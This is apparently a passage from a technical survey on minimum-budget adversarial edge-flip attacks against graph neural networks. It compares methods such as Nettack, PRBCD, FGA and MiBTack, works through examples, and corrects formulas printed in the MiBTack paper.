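Fractional edges cause a more serious problem, because they can make an attack look stronger than any real one. Suppose the target again has d = 4, and two identical nodes each have one edge. A whole new edge from the target to either node gets weight 1/√(5·3) ≈ 0.258. Two half edges, one to each node, use the same budget but get 0.5/√(5·2.5) ≈ 0.141 each, or 0.283 in total, about 10% more than the whole edge. The half edges raise the new neighbours' degrees by less, so the averaging reduces their influence less. An attack that succeeds with two half edges may therefore fail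 when the attacker has to choose one whole edge.

Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the relaxation error, which is the difference that rounding makes. Zhang and colleagues turn every non-zero entry into 1 before testing whether an attack has succeeded, so the budgets they find are for discrete graphs.

Rounding during the search can also erase progress. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit a GNN's removal of data it was trained on, gives the example of an absent edge whose entry rises from 0 to 0.2 in one gradient step. Rounding immediately would return the entry to 0. The paper's attack instead adjusts an unrestricted number for each edge, converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with a smooth function, and rounds only at the end. The paper presents rounding at every step as standard PGD, but the version by Xu and colleagues also waits until the end.

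Relaxation could in theory certify that a node's minimum budget is greater than D. Every attack with at most D whole flips also satisfies the relaxed limit, so if no fractional attack with a sum of at most D succeeds, no attack with D or fewer whole flips can succeed either. PGD cannot prove that no fractional attack succeeds, because it may miss one that does.

### Why PGD cannot simply swap its two conditions

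A fixed-budget attack can use PGD because the budget limit is simple enough to project onto with a subtraction and some clipping. The minimum-budget problem instead requires a negative margin. Projecting onto the set of attacks that meet this condition would mean finding the successful attack nearest to a given point. If that point is the unchanged graph and distance is measured in flips, this projection is the minimum-budget problem itself.

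The set of successful attacks is also not convex, even for a linear model, once there are three classes. Suppose one attack makes class B win and another makes class C win:

| | Score for A (correct) | Score for B | Score for C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | B |
| Attack 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | C |
| Halfway between them | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A |

Two attacks can both succeed while the fractional attack halfway between them fails. ReLU can cause this problem even with only two classes. A search may therefore settle on the nearest successful attack in one direction when a smaller one exists in another. MiBTack avoids projecting onto the set of successful attacks by searching within a budget, which it raises after a failed attack and lowers after a successful one.

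### What gradients get wrong

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but flipping an edge moves an entry of the adjacency matrix from 0 to 1. Gradient attacks usually estimate the effect of a flip by multiplying the gradient by the change in the entry, as in the description of a standard attack in *The Confidence Trap* (2026). The estimate would be exact if the loss changed linearly with the entry.

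In a GCN it doesn't, because the new edge raises the degrees that its own weight is divided by. Suppose the attacker can connect the target to one of two nodes. The first has one neighbour, and the second has nine but does twice as much damage for the same weight. Both additions dilute the target's existing information equally, so only the new neighbour's own contribution matters:

| | Gradient's estimate | True effect in one layer |
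|---|---|---|
| Node with one neighbour | 1/√(4·2) ≈ 0.354 | 1/√(5·3) ≈ 0.258 |
| Node with nine neighbours | 2/√(4·10) ≈ 0.316 | 2/√(5·11) ≈ 0.270 |

The gradient overestimates both effects, but it overestimates the first by more, so it ranks the two nodes in the wrong order. With ReLU, it can miss an effect entirely. In the earlier example, an entry at −3 has a gradient of zero, even though two flips together would raise it above zero. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found flips at every Cora-ML node whose gradient had the wrong sign, so a flip that appeared to help the attack would have made it worse.

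The choice of loss also affects the search. Accuracy on a single target is either 0 or 1, so it doesn't show which failed attack came closest. Most attacks therefore use the margin or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Geisler and colleagues think cross-entropy is often sufficient for a single node. In whole-graph experiments by Xu and colleagues, cross-entropy did better by 0.2 percentage points on Cora, but a version of the margin did better by 1.1 points on Citeseer.

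The margin includes only the highest-scoring wrong class, which is a weakness when there are many classes. For the Cora node with probability 0.857 on the correct topic, the runner-up had 0.055 and the next class 0.036. The small gap between those two is weak evidence of which class the attacker can reach with the fewest flips, but the first gradient step will favour the runner-up.

Some versions of the margin stop changing once the node is misclassified, so they provide no gradient for finding flips that could be dropped. Geisler and colleagues found that when many nodes share a budget, this can also make a misclassified node correctly classified again. Updates for other nodes keep raising the total weight of the flips above the budget, and each projection back to the budget weakens the flips that had worked. They recommend applying tanh, a function that flattens out at both ends, to the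 margin. The objective then still favors keeping a misclassified node past the decision boundary, but improves little if the node moves much further.

### Memory and random blocks

Gradient attacks that consider adding edges often store the whole adjacency matrix, including a zero for every missing edge. Geisler and colleagues calculate that this takes 1.56 GB for Pubmed and 115 GB for a citation graph of 169,000 arXiv papers. Storing only the existing edges takes 1.8 MB and 23 MB, respectively. Running the attack takes several times more memory than storing the matrix, about 20 GB for Pubmed.

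Zhang and colleagues state that MiBTack's memory use is proportional to the square of the number of nodes, because it works with the full matrix of node pairs. In principle, an attack on only the target's own edges needs less memory, since it has just one variable for each other node. Quadratic memory use is harder to avoid when the attacker may flip any edge in the graph.

Geisler and colleagues address this with Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PRBCD), one of the two attacks that used 770 or so flips in the comparison with MiBTack. It works on a random block of possible flips instead of all of them:

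1. Draw a block of b possible flips at random and set their entries to 0.
2. Calculate the gradient for these entries only, take a step, and project the entries so that their sum is within the budget.
3. Keep the entries that are still above zero and replace the others with new random flips. If more than half are above zero, replace the lowest half of the block.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing flips and fine-tune the entries that remain.
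5. Draw whole flips at random, using the entries as probabilities.

In its last step, PRBCD draws several sets of edge changes and returns the one that works best, according to *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023). The extra memory it needs depends on the block size b, not on the number of possible edges. Combined with a GNN built for very large graphs, PRBCD could attack single nodes in a graph of 111 million papers using 11 GB.

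PRBCD makes this saving by leaving most flips untested. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* ran it on the graph of 169,000 papers with a block of one million flips, replacing flips for 200 rounds and then keeping the best block fixed for another 50. The graph has about 14.3 billion pairs of nodes, so even 200 completely new blocks would have covered only 1.4% of them. Geisler and colleagues argue that an effective attack does not need to test every edge. That is reasonable for an attack that makes thousands of flips, where many are about equally useful. But in a search for the minimum budget, leaving one flip untested can mean finding a budget of two when the true minimum is one. If the attacker can change only the target's own edges, though, all 169,000 or so possible flips fit into a single block.

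### Searching over whole flips

Some recent attacks don't use gradients. EvA, by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many random sets of flips, runs the model on each, and keeps the most damaging. It then combines parts of these sets, changes some flips at random, and repeats. EvA works only with whole flips, so there is no rounding gap. Running the model on a whole set also captures all interactions among its flips, but EvA needs one run for every set it tests.

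Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked single nodes in Cora-ML with budgets from one to ten edge flips, stopping when the prediction changed. PRBCD failed to change the prediction for 16 nodes, and EvA failed for two. For at least 14 nodes, then, PRBCD's search missed an attack that EvA found within the same budget.

PRBCD did better than EvA with a budget of one, so EvA must have missed some single flips that work. Neither search should miss any at this budget, because a target in Cora-ML has about 2,800 possible flips of its own edges, and testing them all would take well under a second at the speed assumed earlier. That test would also prove which nodes have a minimum budget of one, at least for an attacker who can change only the target's edges.

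## Greedy search and repeated fixed-budget attacks

If no single flip changes the prediction, a tester can search greedily by keeping the flip that lowered the margin most, trying each remaining flip on the changed graph, and repeating until the prediction changes. For a target in Cora, three rounds take 2,484 + 2,483 + 2,482 = 7,449 model runs, compared with 2.55 billion for testing every set of three flips.

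If greedy search scores every flip with the real model, it can overestimate the minimum b(v) only when its answer is three or more. The first round tests all single flips, so if the attack first succeeds in the second round, b(v) is exactly two. The best-known greedy attacks lose this guarantee because they use shortcuts to score flips faster.

### Nettack

Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues, plans its flips on a linear stand-in with the same form as a two-layer SGC:

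    scores = Â²XW

X holds the feature vectors of all nodes, and W is a single weight matrix that replaces the two layers' weight matrices. Â holds the averaging weights 1/√(d(u)·d(v)), so Â² gives each node's weight in every other node's prediction after two rounds of averaging. Nettack trains W on the unchanged graph and then keeps it fixed.

For each permitted flip, Nettack calculates the stand-in's margin on the changed graph from the scores before softmax. It makes the flip that gives the lowest margin and repeats this until the budget runs out. It can also change a node's features, such as the words recorded for a paper, when that lowers the margin more than a flip would.

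Scoring is fast because XW stays the same when only edges change, and only the target's row of Â² matters. For a target t and another node u, the entry in that row is

    [ a(t,u)/d(t) + a(t,u)/d(u) + Σ a(t,k)·a(k,u)/d(k) ] / √( d(t)·d(u) )

where a(t,u) is 1 if an edge joins t and u, and the sum runs over all other nodes k. A flip changes one edge and two degrees, so Nettack can replace the few affected terms without multiplying the matrices again. Suppose a target with d = 4 gains an edge to a node with d = 2, and the two have no neighbours in common. Their d's rise to 5 and 3, and the new neighbour gets weight (1/5 + 1/3)/√(5·3) ≈ 0.14. If the new neighbour's other neighbour has d = 4, it also enters the target's prediction, with weight (1/3)/√(5·4) ≈ 0.07.

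These scores are exact for the stand-in model, including the effects of changing node degrees, which gradients estimate incorrectly. But the best edge flip for the stand-in may not be the best for a GCN with ReLU.

Nettack also rejects flips that would noticeably alter the graph's degree distribution. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree x is roughly proportional to x^−α for some number α. Nettack estimates α for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the degrees of both graphs pooled. It then measures how much better two separate values fit than one shared value:

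    Λ = 2 · (log-likelihood with separate α) − 2 · (log-likelihood with shared α)

It allows the flip only if Λ is below about 0.004. A conventional test at the 5% level would allow values up to 3.84. The stricter limit would reject 95% of pairs of independent samples from the same distribution. An altered graph can still pass, because it shares nearly all its degrees with the original.

The test narrows the set of permitted attacks, so it can raise the minimum budget but never lower it. Nettack also applies the test after every flip, so it can't reach a set of flips that passes as a whole if every order of making them produces an intermediate graph that fails. Zügner and colleagues ran a version without the test, which is the right one to compare with attacks that limit only the number of flips.

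A tester can turn Nettack into a minimum-budget attack by running the real model after each edge flip and stopping at the first misclassification. A ten-flip run begins with the same flips as a three-flip run, so the tester doesn't need a separate run for each budget. The tester records the first success because a later flip, chosen using the stand-in model, could restore the correct prediction.

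In their main experiments with Nettack, Zügner and colleagues instead gave each target a budget of its degree plus two, and only 1% of targets in Cora-ML were still correctly classified after retraining. They also found that about three changes were enough on average to make the stand-in model misclassify a target, but that count includes feature changes as well as edge flips.

### FGA and DICE

Before each flip, FGA, the attack by Chen and colleagues, uses the GCN itself to compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for every pair of nodes in one calculation. A positive value means that adding an edge should raise the loss, and a negative value means that deleting one should. FGA ignores impossible changes, such as adding an edge that already exists, and flips the pair with the largest absolute gradient. In their timings on Cora, it was much faster than Nettack. But because FGA never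 tests most single flips, it can miss one that would have changed the prediction.

Chen and colleagues also varied which edges FGA could change. On Cora with a GCN, FGA changed an average of 3.21 edges when limited to the target's own edges, 2.54 when it could change any edge, and 6.77 when limited to edges not attached to the target.

A perfect search that could change any edge would never need more changes than one limited to the target's own edges. FGA did need more in some tests on other models. Against GraphGAN, another method for learning from graphs, it averaged 13.47 changes with a free choice of edges and 11.95 with only the target's own, for the best-connected papers in Citeseer. The higher average can't be the true minimum, because changing only the target's own edges took fewer changes. Part of the gap may arise because FGA chose its changes using a GCN rather than GraphGAN.

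DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", doesn't use the model. It was originally a method for hiding communities in social networks. Chen and colleagues' version uses up to half of its changes to delete random edges of the target, and the rest to connect the target to random nodes of other classes. With 20 changes, it succeeded on 55% of Cora targets, compared with 6% for changes that ignored both the model and the classes.

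The figures for DICE on Cora are not quite consistent. It failed on 45.05% of targets, and at 20 changes each, these failures account for 9.01 of the 9.13 changes it made on average per target. That leaves an average of about 0.2 changes per successful attack, although each should take at least one. Chen and colleagues may have measured the success rate after all 20 changes but counted changes only up to the first misclassification. Later random changes would then have restored some correct predictions.

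### Fewer candidates: GOttack

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) keeps Nettack's linear stand-in but scores fewer flips. It counts how often each node occupies each of 73 possible positions across every connected group of five nodes in the graph. It then considers only edges between the target and nodes whose two most common positions are numbers 15 and 18. Both are end positions, three or four edges from another end of the group, so these nodes, about 23% of the total, tend to lie on the graph's periphery.

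Alom and colleagues chose these positions because existing attacks already favour them. On Cora, nodes in these positions make up 24% of the graph but appear in 77% of Nettack's first flips. On Polblogs, the figures are 9% and 97.5%. But on Pubmed they appear in only 25% of first flips, so GOttack excludes Nettack's first choice for three-quarters of the targets. This is risky when searching for minimum budgets, because the excluded flips may include the only single flip that works. The time saved also varies, from 44% on BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers, to nothing on Pubmed.

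Alom and colleagues reported that, with one edge flip per target on Cora, GOttack made a GCN misclassify 41.5% of targets, compared with 34.1% for Nettack. GOttack's advantage disappeared when Ngo and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, tuned the models and included more high-degree targets. With retraining, Nettack succeeded on 33.5% of targets and GOttack on 33.3%. Without retraining, the rates were 29.6% for Nettack and 28.5% for GOttack.

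Both papers report the share of targets misclassified at fixed budgets, not the number of edge flips each successful attack used. Alom and colleagues suggest adaptive budgets as future work, since five flips affect a node with two edges much more than one with 2,000.

### A smaller set that greedy search misses

Greedy search can use more flips than necessary even when flips don't interact. Suppose the correct class, A, scores 4.0 above class B and 6.4 above class C. Three available flips each reduce the gap to B by 1.5, and two others each reduce the gap to C by 3.3. No other flip has any effect. The margin is the smaller of the two gaps.

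| Flips made | Gap to B | Gap to C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| One towards B | 2.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| One towards C | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Two towards B | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Two towards C | 4.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Three towards B | −0.5 | 6.4 | −0.5 |

In the first round, a flip towards B gives a margin of 2.5 and a flip towards C gives 3.1, so greedy search chooses B. It chooses B again in the second round and succeeds with three flips, although two towards C would have been enough. Zhang and colleagues call greedy search "myopic" for this reason. Using cross-entropy, as FGA does, doesn't help here. If the gaps are differences between pre-softmax scores, B is about 11 times as probable as C at the start, and a flip towards B has a gradient score about five times as high as a flip towards C.

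Several remedies exist. The costs below are for a Cora target, which has six wrong classes.

| Method | Runs of the model | Flips found in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 7,449 | 3 |
| One greedy search per wrong class | up to 44,694 | 2 |
| Keep the four best partial sets each round | 12,416 | 2 |
| Test every pair | 3.08 million | 2 |
| Afterwards, try undoing each flip | 3 more | 3 |
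| Afterwards, try replacing two flips with one | 7,443 more | 3 |

A separate search for each class lowers only the gap to that class. If every flip has a fixed effect, as here, the smallest result across these searches is the true minimum, for the same reason as in the mean-score example. In a GCN, the effects of flips interact, so this is no longer guaranteed. Separate searches make no difference on Polblogs because it has only two classes.

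Keeping several partial sets works only if the list is long enough. If it had only three places, the three flips towards B would fill it and the search would lose C. Testing every pair of flips can find two that work only together, but it takes over 400 times as much computation as the greedy search.

Undoing unnecessary flips takes so little computation that it is always worth doing, but it doesn't help here because all three flips towards B are needed once the search has chosen B. The replacement step, which Lowd and Meek used against spam filters, also fails because one flip towards each class leaves a margin of 2.5.

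### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

Greedy attacks cover every budget in one run, but PGD and PRBCD may choose quite different edge flips at different budgets. A tester therefore has to run either of them at several budgets to find a minimum.

Binary search halves the range of possible budgets with each run. If 16 flips are known to work, it finds the smallest successful budget between 1 and 16 in four runs. Confirming that 16 flips work takes a fifth run, and each doubling of the range adds one more.

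Raising the budget one flip at a time, starting from one, takes as many runs as the minimum number of flips, so it needs fewer runs than binary search when that number is small. MiBTack used 330 flips for 250 Cora targets, an average of 1.3 per target. With an equally good fixed-budget solver, counting up would take 330 runs, compared with 1,250 for binary search. Zhang and colleagues call a grid or binary search for each node "unbearable in practice", but that seems too strong for a graph like Cora. Their objection is stronger for nodes that need many flips.

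The greater problem is reliability. A tester can confirm a success by running the model on the changed graph, but a failure may only mean that the solver missed a set that works. In this example, the true minimum is five, and the solver's only mistake is to fail at a budget of eight:

| Run | No mistakes | False failure at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 works, leaving 1–8 | 8 fails, leaving 9–16 |
| 2 | 4 fails, leaving 5–8 | 12 works, leaving 9–12 |
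| 3 | 6 works, leaving 5–6 | 10 works, leaving 9–10 |
| 4 | 5 works: answer 5 | 9 works: answer 9 |

One false failure nearly doubles the answer, because binary search never rechecks the budgets it has ruled out. Counting up is less sensitive to such errors. If the solver failed at five and succeeded at six, the answer would be only one too high.

Repeating each failed run from a new random start makes false failures less likely but requires more runs. A tester can also remove unnecessary flips after each success. If the set found with a budget of 12 shrank to six flips, the tester would know that the failure with a budget of eight was false and could continue searching below six.

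### Attacks that use only the predicted label

Mu and colleagues use binary search differently. They attack a model that classifies whole graphs. Their attacker can submit a graph and see the predicted class but not the scores, so it can't use the margin to guide the attack.

The attack gives each pair of nodes a number and multiplies all the numbers by a shared scale factor, which increases from zero. A pair's edge flips when its scaled number reaches 0.5. A binary search over the scale factor finds a point where the predicted label changes. The attack then adds up the amounts by which the scaled numbers exceed 0.5 and uses this total instead of the number of flips, because the total changes smoothly.

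To reduce the total, the attack tries 100 small random shifts of the numbers in each round. One query per shift shows whether it helps, and the attack then moves in the average direction of improvement. It starts from a successful set of random flips, which it looks for first within clusters of closely connected nodes, then between clusters, and finally anywhere in the graph.

Mu and colleagues tested the attack on graphs made from images of objects (COIL), graphs from the film database IMDB, and small molecules (NCI1). They allowed the attacker to flip up to 20% of all pairs of nodes. They averaged the number of flips over successful attacks only, whereas Chen and colleagues counted each failure as 20 flips.

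| Graphs | Average edges | Success rate | Flips after the initial search | Flips at the end | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 54 | 92% | 8.88 | 4.33 | 1,622 |
| IMDB | 97 | 82% | 17.27 | 16.19 | 1,800 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 89% | 12.57 | 7.16 | 1,822 |

The second stage halved the number of flips on COIL but barely reduced it on IMDB. The data do not show whether IMDB's graphs need about 16 flips or the search missed smaller sets. A tester with direct access to the model could check the smallest cases by trying every possible set of flips. An average COIL graph has about 220 pairs of nodes, and so about 1.8 million sets of up to three flips. At 10,000 model runs per second, testing them all would take three minutes.

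A later paper on black-box attacks, *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, returned to fixed budgets. It reports success rates for a given number of changed edges, not the number of edits per successful attack. Its main comparison used only 50 queries per attack.

### Counterfactual explanations

Research on explaining GNNs made a similar shift from fixed to minimum budgets. According to Lucic and colleagues, earlier methods identified the part of a graph that mattered for a prediction, but the user had to specify its size in advance. Their deletion-only method, CF-GNNExplainer, finds the size itself.

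It gives each edge near the target an adjustable number, converts this to a value between 0 and 1, and deletes the edge if the value is below 0.5. All edges are present at the start. The loss has two parts:

    loss = prediction loss + β · (number of deleted edges)

The prediction loss pushes the model away from its original prediction and switches off as soon as the prediction changes. Only the second part of the loss then remains, and it favours restoring edges. If the original prediction returns, the prediction loss switches on again. The search can therefore cross the decision boundary repeatedly, which gives it several chances to find a smaller set of deleted edges. A larger β puts more weight on deleting few edges.

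Lucic and colleagues do report edits per success, and their average of fewer than three deletions is small enough for brute-force search. If 20 edges are close enough to affect the target, there are only 1,350 sets of one to three deletions. A tester could check them all in under a second and prove the minimum number of deletions needed to flip the prediction.

Newer explainers increasingly add edges, which removes this advantage. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations with added edges can be useful too, for example in networks of drug interactions. Explainers differ in which edges they can add, and this affects how many changes they need. According to *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), C2Explainer can add only edges from a larger graph specified in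 advance. Its smallest explanation may therefore need more changes than an attacker would need if free to choose any edges.

*Beyond Edge Deletion* minimises a distance that combines edge edits with changes to node features, so a small distance doesn't necessarily mean few edge changes. *ATEX-CF* is closer to the minimum-budget problem because it explains predictions for single nodes with both edge additions and deletions.

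## MiBTack: gradient search with a changing budget

MiBTack adapts FMN, the image attack by Pintor and colleagues, to graphs. FMN changes the budget after every gradient step, so a single run both improves the attack and searches for the smallest budget. This avoids solving a separate fixed-budget problem for each possible budget.

### The image attack behind MiBTack

FMN keeps track of the current change to the image, δ, and a limit on the size of that change, D. It repeats two steps:

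1. Adjust the limit. If the model misclassifies the changed image, FMN lowers D by a small percentage, and to no more than the size of the smallest successful change so far. If the model is still right, FMN raises D by the same percentage.
2. Adjust the change. FMN takes one gradient step that lowers the margin, then projects δ back within the limit. When the limit is on the number of changed values, the projection keeps the D largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

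Until its first success, FMN instead sets the limit by estimating the distance to the decision boundary as the margin divided by the size of the gradient. After that, the image moves back and forth across the boundary, and both kinds of step shrink so that the search settles. Pintor and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum, meaning it is better than similar attacks but not necessarily the best overall.

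The result also depends on the attack's settings. On one model that classifies handwritten digits, FMN changed a median of 9 pixels when Pintor and colleagues tried several settings on each image and kept the best result. With the same settings for every image, the median was 33. The model was the same in both cases, so most of these images needed far fewer than 33 pixel changes.

### What had to change for edges

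An edge can only be present or absent, unlike a pixel, which can become lighter or darker by any amount. Zhang and colleagues therefore let each flip take any value between 0 and 1. Negative values have no meaning here, so MiBTack keeps the largest values, whereas FMN keeps those with the largest absolute values.

Changing the budget by a percentage works badly when the budget is small. If an attack with three flips succeeds, a 5% cut lowers the limit to 2.85, which allows two flips. If the attack then fails, a 5% rise brings the limit to 2.99, which still allows only two. MiBTack avoids this by always changing the budget by at least one flip. It also starts with a budget of one instead of estimating the distance to the boundary.

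### Later sparse attacks on images

Several later papers improved on FMN or compared it with newer attacks. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) made it possible to swap out FMN's loss, update rule and step-size schedule, and tuned them automatically for each model. A rescaled margin usually worked better than the margin itself. But they limited how much any pixel could change, not how many pixels changed, so it is unclear whether the same tuning would help with edge flips.

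Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, worked directly on the number of changed values. A count has no useful gradient, so their attack, also called σ-zero, replaces it with a smooth approximation:

    Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + 0.001)

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, and a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. While the model is right, σ-zero lowers both the margin and the approximate count. Once the model is wrong, it lowers only the count, much as CF-GNNExplainer does. σ-zero has no budget. It sets every change below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold after a success and lowering it after a failure.

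σ-zero found much smaller attacks than FMN. On one model for CIFAR10, the median number of changed values fell from 52 to 32, and on one for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it fell from 58 to 23. FMN had succeeded on every image in both tests, but its typical result was far above the minimum.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) scored attacks against the smallest change that any tested attack had found for each image. An attack that always matched this best known result would score 100%, but no attack of any kind did. Among attacks that limit the number of changed values, σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR10 and FMN scored 85.3%. The best known result may still be larger than the true minimum.

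MiBTack uses FMN's scheme, so it may have the same weakness. But the size of the gap on images doesn't apply to graphs, because an image has thousands of adjustable values, while many nodes in a citation network need only one or two edge flips.

### A trial flip towards each wrong class

The first gradient step favours the runner-up class, which may not be the easiest to reach. Zhang and colleagues point out that this early choice tends to persist. Each edge flip towards the runner-up raises its probability, so later gradients keep favouring it.

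MiBTack therefore begins with a one-flip trial attack towards each wrong class, six in total on Cora. In each trial, it looks for the flip that most reduces the gap between the correct class and the wrong one. It then picks the class whose gap fell the most and starts the main search from that flip. Zhang and colleagues considered running a full minimum-budget attack towards every class but rejected this as too slow.

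The trial can pick the wrong class because MiBTack measures the gaps in probabilities, and after softmax a class that is still far behind gains little probability even when its score rises a lot. In the greedy example from the previous section, class B takes three flips to reach and class C takes two. One flip closes the gap in scores before softmax by 1.5 for B and 3.3 for C, so a trial that used these scores would correctly choose C. In probabilities, the gap falls from 0.962 to 0.847 for B and from 0.979 to 0.898 for C. The fall is larger for B, so the search would start towards the wrong class.

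Zhang and colleagues call the trial a fast one-step attack, which suggests that it follows a gradient instead of testing every flip. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that one-step attacks on images often choose poor pixels when they may change only a few. Testing every flip would avoid this problem. On Cora it would take 2,484 model runs, one per flip. The six other classes wouldn't need separate runs, because each run gives the probabilities of all the classes.

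### One round of the search

Each round of the main search begins with a gradient step:

    δ̃ = δ − α · g / ‖g‖₂

Here g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the entries of δ, ‖g‖₂ is its length, and α is the step size, which starts at 1.0. Dividing g by its length makes the length of the step independent of the gradient's size. This helps when the model is very confident, because small changes in δ then barely affect its probabilities, which makes the gradient small.

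MiBTack then projects the result onto the current budget D. It finds the (D+1)-th largest entry, subtracts it from every entry, and clips the results to between 0 and 1. The entries in the earlier PGD example were 1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. With a budget of two, MiBTack subtracts the third-largest entry, 0.6, and clipping leaves 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. Xu and colleagues' projection left three non-zero entries.

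To test the attack, MiBTack turns every non-zero entry into a full flip and runs the model. Both 0.7 and 0.3 become 1, so MiBTack tests one particular pair of flips in this round and doesn't need to draw random sets. The next gradient step continues from the fractions 0.7 and 0.3.

The subtraction also helps MiBTack replace weak flips. Suppose the budget is one, and the search currently favours flip X, with an entry of 0.5. Each gradient step adds 0.1 to X and 0.3 to a better flip, Y, which starts at zero. FMN's projection would keep the larger entry as it is and set the other to zero:

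| Round | X and Y with MiBTack's projection | X and Y with FMN's projection |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| 1 | 0.3, 0 | 0.6, 0 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0.1 | 0.8, 0 |

With MiBTack's projection, X's lead over Y shrinks every round because X's gain is smaller, and Y replaces X in the third round. FMN's projection resets Y to zero each time, so Y never catches up. Real gradients change from round to round, so replacements are less regular than in this example.

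### How the budget moves

After each test, MiBTack sets the next budget with one of two rules:

    after a success:   D ← min( D − 1, D · (1 − β) )
    after a failure:   D ← max( D + 1, D · (1 + β) )

The budget rate β starts at 0.1, so the budget changes by 10% or by one flip, whichever is more. For a node whose minimum budget is three, and a search that always finds a working set when the budget allows one, the first rounds are:

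| Round | Budget | Result | Smallest success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | none |
| 2 | 2 | fails | none |
| 3 | 3 | succeeds | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | fails | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | succeeds | 3 |

The budget then alternates between two and three, and MiBTack returns the smallest successful set. In practice, the budget can overshoot at first because MiBTack takes only one gradient step before raising it. Three flips may fail in round 3 only because the search has not yet found the right ones.

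At larger budgets, the percentage determines how much the budget changes. From a budget of 40, a successful attack lowers the budget to 36 and a failed one raises it to 44. If the attack then fails at 36, the budget rises to 39.6, which allows 39 flips. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves the budget 1% lower, so the search gradually covers the budgets in between.

Once the attack reaches the decision boundary, MiBTack runs for a further 800 rounds by default, a number called the patience. Over these rounds, α and β shrink along a cosine curve, fastest in the middle. If they shrink to zero, α is about 0.85 after 200 rounds, 0.5 after 400 and 0.15 after 600. At a budget near 40, β stops affecting the size of the budget change after about 530 rounds, when it has fallen from 10% to 2.5% and the change has reached its minimum of one flip. MiBTack also stops as soon as it finds a successful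 attack with one flip.

Each round takes one gradient calculation and one test, so the 800 rounds take about 1,600 calculations. On Cora, that is comparable to testing each possible flip once.

Zhang and colleagues varied these settings. Raising the patience beyond 200 rounds did not reduce the total number of flips any further, so the default of 800 leaves a wide margin. The step size α mattered more. If α was too small, the entries of δ barely moved and the search settled on worse sets. If it was too large, the search did not settle well. Changing β between 0.005 and 1 made little difference, partly because for any β up to 0.1, the budget changes by exactly one flip whenever it is 10 or less. Within that range, β has no effect on nodes that need only a few flips.

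### What each part contributes

To test the parts of MiBTack, Zhang and colleagues left out the starting trial in one variant and replaced the gradient search with a greedy one in another. The table gives the total number of flips for 250 targets with a GCN. Every variant changed the prediction for all the targets.

| Graph | Greedy search instead | No starting trial | Full MiBTack |
|---|---|---|---|
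| Cora | 385 | 364 | 330 |
| Citeseer | 484 | 459 | 444 |
| Polblogs | 2,038 | 1,967 | 1,961 |
| Pubmed | 357 | 353 | 348 |

The starting trial saved 34 flips on Cora, which has seven classes, and 15 on Citeseer, which has six. It saved only five on Pubmed, which has three, and six on Polblogs, which has two. This fits the trial's purpose, because Polblogs has only one wrong class to aim for. The six flips saved there may come from starting the search at a different point.

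The contribution of the gradient search is harder to isolate. The greedy variant's totals are the same as FGA's on Polblogs and Pubmed and one flip higher on Cora, so the variant may be more or less FGA, which has no starting trial. If so, it should be compared with MiBTack without the trial. By that comparison, the gradient search saved 21 flips on Cora, 25 on Citeseer, 71 on Polblogs and four on Pubmed, or about 1% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues give one total for each variant and no measure of how much it varies between runs or choices of targets, so the differences on Pubmed could be due to chance.

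### Errors in the printed formulas

Some of the formulas in the MiBTack paper contradict its text. Anyone who implements the attack from the paper needs these corrections:

| Part of the attack | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂ | δ − α · g / ‖g‖₂ |
| Condition for another round | patience ≤ 0 | patience > 0, and no one-flip success yet |
| Success at confidence level γ | L(a′) < γ | L(a′) < −γ |
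| Choice of starting class | largest remaining gap | largest fall in the gap |

With a plus sign, the gradient step would raise the margin and strengthen the correct prediction. The plus probably comes from FMN's printed algorithm, where it is correct because the algorithm has already multiplied the gradient by −1.

The loop as printed would never start, because the patience begins at 800. According to the paper's description, the attack ends when the patience runs out or when it has found a one-flip attack.

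The confidence level γ is for attackers who want to push a node well past the boundary. Zhang and colleagues used values up to 0.20 in their retraining experiments. Suppose γ is 0.20, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.35. The margin of 0.10 is below γ, so the printed condition would count a correct prediction as a successful attack. The corrected condition requires a wrong class to lead by more than 0.20. The two conditions are the same when γ is zero, the default.

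The printed algorithm never tests the unchanged graph, so a node that the model already misclassifies could get a found budget of one instead of zero. Checking the unchanged graph first prevents this. Also, the patience starts to run down only after the attack reaches the boundary, so the search would never end for a node whose prediction no permitted set of flips can change. Setting a maximum number of rounds ensures that it stops.

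### Why repeated crossing does not prove a minimum

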